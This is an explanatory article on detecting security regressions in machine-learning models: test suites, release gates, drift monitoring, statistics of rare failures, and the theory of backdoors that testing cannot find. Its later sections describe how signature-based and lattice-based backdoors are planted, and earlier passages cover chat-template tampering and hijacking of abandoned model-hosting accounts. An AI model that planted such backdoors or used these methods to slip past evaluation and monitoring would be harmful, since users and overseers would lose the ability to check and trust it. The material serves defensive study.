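# Catching security regressions in machine-learning models by evaluation and monitoring

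## Security regressions and the checks meant to catch them

A security regression is a change that makes a machine-learning model less resistant to misuse, manipulation or data leakage than an earlier version was. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that a new release introduces into something that used to work. Developers often retrain models, fine-tune them on new data, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and rewrite the instructions and code around them. Any of these steps can weaken a model's defences.

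Developers have three main ways to catch security regressions in a model. They run an evaluation suite, a fixed set of test inputs with rules for scoring the model's responses, on each new version. They then apply a release gate, a rule for deciding from the results whether to release the version, block it or send it for human review. Once the version is live, they monitor it for drift, which is a change over time in the model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

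A security regression is different from a loss of quality. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of a data source that switches from miles to kilometres. A model trained on miles will then make worse predictions for everyone, but this gives an attacker no particular advantage. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to keep chat models refusing harmful requests, reports an experiment in which Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Both models became substantially less safe even though the data contained nothing harmful, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples. A developer who tested only the models' maths would have had no reason to withhold either one.

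### Degradation and manipulation

Regressions can be accidental (degradation) or caused by someone who wanted the model to fail (manipulation). The difference matters for testing because an attacker may try to hide the regression.

Retraining can degrade a model even when the developer meant to improve it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Five of the successors misbehaved less often than the model they replaced, and four more often. The increases in the Grok and GPT families, 22.8 and 14.9 percentage points, were too large to attribute to sampling error. Those scenarios test whether an agent keeps to its constraints, which is related to resisting an attacker but not the same. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026)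 tested resistance to attack more directly, using automated searches for prompts that draw out harmful content. Gemma 3 did worse than its family's trend, mostly on cybercrime and misinformation, but Gemma 4 did best of all. The study could not determine why. The training data mix or the safety training method may have changed, or the search may have found more harmful content because the model was more capable.

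Fine-tuning has a similar record. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on harmless datasets with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Datasets built around a single task mostly did little damage. One of these, GSM8K, weakened refusal in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. This is hard to reconcile with the result in *RefusalGuard*, and suggests that a dataset's name does not reliably predict its effect on a particular model.

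Training the same model on the same data gives varying results. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset, whether a run crossed the study's threshold for weakened refusal depended only on the seed. A training recipe that produced a safe model last month may therefore produce an unsafe one today, which is a good reason to test every version of a model instead of testing each recipe once.

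Compression usually means quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list quantization as a possible cause of both kinds of regression. Rounding errors can make a model easier to fool. An attacker can also prepare a model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once quantized.

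A model can also become less secure even if its parameters don't change. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI agents, counts changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory rules and searchable documents as updates too. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them, includes an attack that alters a model's chat template, a short script that arranges instructions and user messages into the text the model reads. Many downloadable models come with such a script, and an attacker can edit it to insert extra instructions whenever a chosen phrase appears.

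Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. NIST's glossary also uses the word for direct tampering with the model's parameters. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the attacker chose. Some sources call a backdoor a trojan.

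Finally, an attacker can replace the model file. In a demonstration recorded by MITRE, security researchers at Unit 42 registered an abandoned account name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and uploaded a malicious model under the old address. Cloud services that still referred to the original model only by name then downloaded the replacement.

No single check suits all these routes. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend safety regression tests against harmful fine-tuning, signed files against tampering in the supply chain, and audit logs and separation of duties against insiders who can change a live system's settings. Only the regression tests examine how the model behaves. A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was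 signed would still pass the signature check.

### One update, from candidate to live service

Suppose a company fine-tunes a new version of its customer-service assistant on recent conversations. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of how organisations build and run machine-learning models, describes the usual release process. The new version goes through automated tests, then an approval step that combines automated evaluation with manual review. The company then deploys it and monitors it continuously, keeping older versions in case it has to roll back.

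The evaluation suite comes first. The company sends the same inputs to the candidate and to the version now in service, which acts as the baseline, and compares the two sets of responses. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends two sets of inputs for every update, a persistent one that allows comparison with the past and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions. It also offers a simple measure of how much has changed:

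D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request.

D can reveal new failures that an improved overall score hides. Suppose the suite holds 1,000 harmful requests, of which the live version refuses 900 and the candidate refuses 920. The candidate might have reached 920 by refusing 50 requests that the live version answered and answering 30 that the live version refused. D is then 80 in 1,000, or 8%, and inspecting those 80 requests would reveal the 30 new failures. However, D compares only outcome types, so it misses cases where both versions answer a request but the candidate's answer is more dangerous. To catch those cases, someone still has to score the content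 of the answers.

At the release gate, the company compares these results with a rule, ideally one it fixed in advance. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, describes a gate for the situation in the invented case, where an update raises the overall score but brings back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. Under this procedure, the company freezes the suite, states in advance how responses will be labelled, and compares the two versions request by request. The verdict is release, block or escalate.

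*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends releasing a new version to customers in stages, with automatic rules for reverting to the old one. In a shadow rollout, the new version processes copies of real requests, but users don't see its replies. In a canary rollout, it serves a small share of users. The survey also recommends turning failures and incidents into new test cases. These measures slow releases, and the survey suggests stricter gates for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read.

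Drift monitoring begins once the candidate is in service. The baseline is now an earlier period of use or the model's training data. The company can see whether customers are asking different things or whether the model is refusing more or less often. It usually cannot see directly whether the answers are right, because live requests come without reference answers.

Both comparisons detect only change, either between versions or over time, so they miss a weakness that was already in the baseline. If the company built its assistant on a downloaded model with a backdoor, every later version could inherit the backdoor and pass both checks.

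### Scores, judges and errors

Reports of such tests rely mainly on two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful to an attacker, so a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean a high attack success rate. In the comparison of Gemma generations, counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful results two- to threefold when the attacks targeted the model the search had found them for, and six- to sixteenfold when they were carried over from one generation to another.

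Each model version may produce thousands of responses, so another language model usually judges which ones are harmful, and these judges disagree. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, a small judge labelled 46 responses harmful, and a larger one agreed on 34 of them. The two agreed about refusals 96.2% of the time, but their agreement on harmfulness was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change a verdict when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A company with unusual rules, such as a bank that forbids its assistant to discuss particular products, may therefore get scores that reflect the judge's definition of safety instead of the bank's. Changing judges between versions can also make a regression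 appear where there is none or hide a real one.

A check can raise a false alarm about something harmless or miss something harmful. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the choice of threshold matters, and a threshold that suited one version of a model may not suit the next. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag dangerous prompts, by keeping the probe and its threshold fixed while the underlying model changed. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged safe prompts about 2.2 times as often. After Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, it flagged them about a quarter as often, but the update also made it miss harmful prompts. Across four later training steps of the OLMo-2 and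 Tulu-3 models, the false-alarm rate hardly changed. Because an update can impair the detector as well as the model, the company has to test both.

A model's inputs can come in different forms, called modalities. The common ones in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy include text, images, audio and video, with sensor data such as lidar and infrared counted as images. If a model accepts photographs or speech as well as text, its score on a text-only test suite may be a poor guide to how it handles an attack that arrives through a camera or a microphone.

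### MITRE's "Validate AI Model" and its two assumptions

MITRE's countermeasure "Validate AI Model" (AML.M0008) covers both testing and monitoring. It recommends testing models for backdoor triggers, potential data leakage and adversarial influence. It also recommends monitoring for drift in the training data and in the relation between inputs and correct answers (concept drift), because such drift "may indicate data tampering and poisoning".

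The catalogue links this countermeasure to ten attack techniques and explains in a sentence how it helps against each. Some of these explanations make stronger claims than others. For a model acquired from outside, validation is supposed to "ensure" that it does not respond to potential triggers. For poisoned training data, robust evaluation can only "help increase confidence" that nothing is wrong, which is easier to defend. None of the ten explanations mentions drift, so the entry does not link its advice on monitoring to any particular attack. It also does not specify which modalities the tests should cover.

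One assumption behind the advice is that tests can elicit the bad behaviour. This is often reasonable for accidental degradation, since a model that has become more willing to answer harmful requests tends to answer some when a tester sends a fair number of them. Backdoors are harder to elicit. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation for the attack to work, and a tester who does not know the trigger has little reason to include it. A text-only test suite cannot include a trigger that is a sound or a pattern of pixels.

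The other assumption is that tampering shows up as drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners go further than MITRE and offer a rule for telling tampering from ordinary drift. They say gradual change is more likely to be ordinary drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to mean that somebody is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want large effects quickly. Some attackers do, but one who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears, so a monitor that tracks averages has little to detect. The rule can also mistake ordinary changes for attacks. In the agencies' own example, a data source switches from miles to kilometres, which would be an abrupt and dramatic change with no attacker involved.

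## How many tests it takes to see a regression

A release gate compares two scores, and both would probably change if the company ran the suite again. The company therefore needs to know how large a difference must be to count as evidence of a regression. That size depends on the number of prompts, how often the two versions behave differently on them, and whether the analysis compares the versions prompt by prompt.

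### Why two runs of the same model differ

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed with the seed for between 13% and 24% of prompts. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%.

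Some of that variation came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to 154 of the prompts, but for 9 of these the judge did not give all five responses the same label.

A steady total can hide many changes in individual verdicts. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a 2026 retest in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

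The choice of prompts adds a second source of chance, because another equally good set would have been a little easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, and calls the variation between answers to the same prompt prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the suite as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of prompts. If a model fails a share p of n independent prompts, with one answer to each, the standard error of that share is

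SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The pass rate, 1 − p, has the same standard error as the failure rate, p. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 1.1% to 2.9%.

A company can ignore data noise if its suite is a list of attacks that worked in the past and it only wants to know whether those attacks work again. In that case, it only has to worry about prediction noise.

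### What a clean result rules out

The formula is no use when a model fails nothing, because it then gives a standard error of zero. However, a bound on the failure rate follows from simple probability. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

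(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, because the drug may still cause them.

For a suite of 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the service handles ten million conversations a day and the tests were a random sample of them, that result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests with no failures. If the suite held only harmful requests, the bound applies only to conversations that contain such requests. If those are one conversation in a hundred, the bound is 100 failures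 a day among them.

When neither of two model versions fails in testing, the results also cannot show which is safer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. In 2,000 runs each, the original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish by direct counting that the training had helped.

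An alternative method, ALE, makes a rare failure common enough to count. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made to each next-token probability and continues past the original model until failures are frequent. It then uses the token probabilities of the failures it found to extrapolate back to the real models' failure rates. With about 1,000 labelled runs per batch, plus an unlabelled scan, 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. Some of those rates were below 1 in 10,000. The two worst estimates were about an eighth of the counted rate and five times the counted rate.

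This is a large saving, but the evidence comes from one model and short pieces of code. ALE also requires someone to specify the failure in advance, and it needs the token probabilities of both versions, which customers of a closed model may not have.

Other methods have different weaknesses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but devote more of their sampling to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, depends on recognising such answers early. Importance sampling draws from an altered model that fails more often, then reweights the results to match the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model seldom produces the failures that matter in the original. Reichherzer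 and colleagues had this problem on one coding task, where two reweighted estimates were less than 2% of the rate found by counting failures.

### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

When failures are common enough to count, the company can compare the versions directly. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 30. The update fixed 5 prompts and broke 15:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
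|---|---:|---:|
| Old version passes | 965 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 15 |

An unpaired comparison uses only the totals, 20 and 30. The difference is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 0.70, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. If the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. Most companies would not block a release on that evidence.

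A paired comparison also uses the fact that both versions answered the same prompts. The 980 prompts on which they agree do not favour either version. If the versions are equally safe, each of the other 20 is as likely to be a fix as a break, so the question is how often 20 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 5 to 15. The exact McNemar test calculates this. With b prompts fixed and c broken,

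p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summing k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of b + c. If b and c are equal, p is 1. Here the sum is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or 0.021, and doubling it gives p = 0.041. The same responses now look like a regression at the usual 5% level.

The exact test misses real differences more often than it has to, because its false-alarm rate is below the nominal level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports a rate barely above 3% at a nominal 5%, even with 100 pairs. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. This lowers p in the example to 0.027. The mid-p test does not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%, but the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios examined.

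Now suppose a different update fixes 20 prompts and breaks 10, reducing total failures from 30 to 20. A release gate based only on the total would let it through, although the exact test gives p = 0.10, so even the improvement is uncertain. Ten prompts that used to be safe now fail, and if some of them are attacks that the company had fixed a year earlier, anyone who kept a copy can use them again. A paired test on the total would not identify these failures because it only compares the number of breaks with the number of fixes, so somebody has to look at the ten prompts.

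*RADE*'s disagreement rate D measures how often the type of outcome changes between versions, including changes that cancel out in the total. For pass/fail outcomes, the estimate of D is (b + c)/n, while the net change in the failure rate is (c − b)/n. D is 2% for the first update and 3% for the second, although the first made the model worse overall and the second made it better. D therefore cannot distinguish improvement from regression. It also does not cover changes on inputs outside the suite.

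D also cannot separate the effect of an update from chance. If an unchanged model answers a harmful prompt 10% of the time, two attempts will disagree 18% of the time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent, on 447 tasks. Changing the harness flipped the result on 9% to 16% of tasks, but rerunning one unchanged setup flipped 13%. A company should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results before drawing conclusions from D.

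### Repeating prompts

Asking each question several times makes it easier to tell where a model's performance really changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, while 8.3% of its questions became reliably worse.

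Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across three upgrade paths and three benchmarks. A comparison using one randomly chosen answer per model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them, and in 88 other cases that did not meet the criteria for a regression. The questions tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, so the rates may not apply to harmful prompts.

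*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found something similar when it compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using ten answers per question. Testing each question only once, at temperature 0, missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, there were no more apparent deteriorations than randomly swapping the version labels could produce, so even ten answers per question may be too few to trust every individual verdict.

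The majority verdict over repeated answers is a poor summary of whether a model refuses a prompt, because an attacker needs only one success. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. But among the prompts that a model had answered harmfully at least once, the median expected number of attempts to get a harmful answer was two. A suite that records only the majority verdict would count many of these prompts as safe.

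Repeating each question makes the overall score more precise, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, since this changes the behaviour under test, so a service that runs at temperature 1 should be tested at that temperature.

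### Statistical power and clustered prompts

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed. For one pass-or-fail answer per version, it reduces to

n ≈ 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true change in the failure rate and D is the disagreement rate. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If D is 2% and δ is 1 percentage point, as in the first example, n is about 1,560. With only 1,000 prompts, the exact test would detect this regression little more than half the time, so the company in the example was somewhat lucky. Detecting a regression half as large, with the same D, would take about 6,300 prompts.

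Small test suites can be almost useless for detecting regressions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, 447 tasks were enough to detect a difference of 5.2 percentage points with 80% power, while 45 tasks could not detect a difference of any size with that power. Repeated answers help when prediction noise is large. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

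A test with low power will often find no significant difference, which is easy to mistake for a pass. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression-testing AI agents, avoids this by allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A version passes only if the test finds no significant regression and has enough power to detect one of the chosen size. Without that power, the result is inconclusive.

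These calculations assume independent prompts, but suites often contain many paraphrases of one request or many attacks built on one template, which tend to pass or fail together. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. In the extreme case, each cluster counts as a single test. If 3,000 tests with no failures consist of 300 requests in ten phrasings each, the rule of three may justify a bound on the failure rate no tighter than 1 in 100.

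The McNemar test also assumes that pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies it to 500 pairs of runs from only 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. Repeated answers to the same prompt are also clustered, so 50 answers to each of 60 prompts are not 3,000 independent tests.

### Testing many metrics at once

A release report may cover refusals, data leakage, several kinds of attack and a dozen languages. If a company tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

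The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. With 20 metrics, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, so the McNemar p-value of 0.041 would no longer count as significant. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of upgrades to document-search systems, uses the Holm correction with exact McNemar tests. Xu and Wu used a less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the changes flagged.

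Correction can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction. A company comparing a candidate with several earlier versions can use the methods in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to more than two models.

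Reducing false alarms means missing more regressions. One sensible compromise is to choose in advance a few metrics that can block a release and use the others to decide what to investigate. Rerunning a failed suite until it passes is a worse idea, because a regressed version with a 50% chance of passing each time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### Choosing a threshold

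The 5% level is a convention, and there is no reason to think it suits every release. If a missed regression costs M and needlessly blocking a sound version costs F, blocking has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a regression exceeds

F / (F + M)

Suppose a company considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It should block any version with more than a 4.8% chance of a regression. Suppose one update in ten contains a regression, and the test catches half of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of sound updates. The probability of a regression is 53% after an alarm and still 5.5% after a clean result, so the company should not release in either case and needs a test with more power. If a miss were only five times as bad, the threshold would be 17% and the company could release after a clean result.

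*RADE* recommends leaving harms that are difficult to price out of the cost calculation and setting a hard limit on the probability of each. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300,000 independent tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

### The assumption behind the figures

These figures assume that the test inputs are drawn from the inputs that matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests miss failures that later appear in use. The live service receives far more queries than the tests include, and those queries may be of a different kind. More tests help with the first problem, but an attacker can deliberately send queries that differ from the tests.

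If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of including a failure. But an attacker who finds a failing prompt can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate on that attacker's traffic may be close to 100%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, can make rare failures much more common. And if no prompt in the suite contains a backdoor's trigger, passing every test puts no limit on the failure rate when the trigger is present, however large the suite is.

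## Proofs about hidden behaviour that testing cannot find

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ such sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the trigger. If the trigger works anywhere in the text, the tester can instead try a million random prompts of 1,000 tokens. Each contains 998 three-token sequences, which raises the chance to about one in a million.

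These figures assume that only the exact trigger works. If 1,000 different tokens worked in each position, a billion sequences would activate the backdoor, and a million random three-token prompts would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. In experiments with planted backdoors, variations of the trigger have often worked too, so one in a billion is close to the worst case for the tester.

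A tester could also choose each prompt based on the replies so far. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that this does not always help. If triggers make up a share ε of all inputs, m queries find one with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. The proof assumes that the triggers are placed at random and that the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input. Every reply before the first trigger is found therefore matches a safe model's and gives no clue about where to look next. If the model reacted even slightly to inputs that resemble a trigger, the tester could use those reactions to guide the search.

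### Backdoors built from digital signatures

Cryptography allows a stronger result, in which an attacker can turn any input into a trigger and testers still cannot find one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

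It can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signed messages. The company treats one part of each application as a message m and another part as a possible signature σ, and adds a signature check to the original classifier h:

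h̃(m, σ) = the company's chosen output, if σ is a valid signature of m
h̃(m, σ) = h(m, σ), otherwise

Ordinary applications fail the signature check and get the usual answer. The two classifiers differ only on validly signed inputs, so any efficient method of finding a difference could also be used to forge signatures efficiently. If the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists. This holds for any classifier and every efficient testing strategy, including those that choose each test based on earlier results. It assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

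This backdoor is black-box undetectable, which means that someone who can only query the classifier cannot efficiently tell it from the original. Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check and suspect a backdoor, but still could not produce an input that activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues report that most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights.

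### Backdoors that leave no trace in the weights

White-box undetectability is a much stronger property. Training uses random numbers, so honest training can produce many different models, each with some probability. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the attacker's models from honest ones noticeably better than by guessing, even when it can read all the weights.

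The 2022 paper proves this for two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. One kind uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

Honest training draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure on the client's own data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal and has a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the classification. Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

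The other theorem covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It relies on sparse principal component analysis being computationally hard. This is the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few variables and along which random-looking data vary unusually widely.

Both theorems are about networks much simpler than those in use today. The Fourier backdoor uses the same secret vector on every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to find the vector and use the backdoor themselves.

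These results limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Suppose a training method produces robust classifiers, meaning ones with no adversarial examples, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An efficient certifier therefore cannot approve the robust classifiers while rejecting the backdoored ones.

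The client could instead verify the training process, but would have to check the source of the random numbers as well as the data and the algorithm, because the white-box attacks tamper only with the random numbers. Such verification takes a lot of resources, and it does not help a client who relies on the supplier to choose the training method.

### Extensions to larger networks

Later papers have tried to cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse-component approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does not give a full white-box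 proof for trained networks, because nobody has a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that obfuscation is far from practical and that even the honest models in the 2024 result have to contain obfuscated circuits. It also credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that the backdoor in the 2022 Fourier construction gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples.

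One backdoor for deep networks makes a model give nearly the same output for very different inputs. The attacker picks a secret vector z, then draws the first layer's random weight matrix A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes the output. Without z, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions about lattice problems. The backdoored and clean models are also statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

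The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must be random, compress its input and stay frozen during training. The remaining layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs. The model's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. A chatbot trained end to end would not normally meet the first condition.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

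A defender who cannot find a trigger before release may still recognise one in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
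4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by relearning the function. It labels a small random sample of inputs with the function it received, trains a new function on them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has roughly an 80% chance of containing none that the attacker altered. If it contains none, the new function will probably give the original answer on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

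With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find before release. But d grows with the number of parameters, so for a large network the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs.

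An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches, because few inputs reach a deep leaf. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits.

The game's least realistic feature is that the trigger is random, whereas real attackers usually choose their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that letting the attacker choose the trigger would make defence impossible in their game, because nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

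### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that cleans a model's answers without establishing whether the model has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

The simplest example is a program that adds two numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The random number hides the original sum from the program, so its errors on x + y no longer matter. Each of the three calls fails at most about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many values of u is almost always right.

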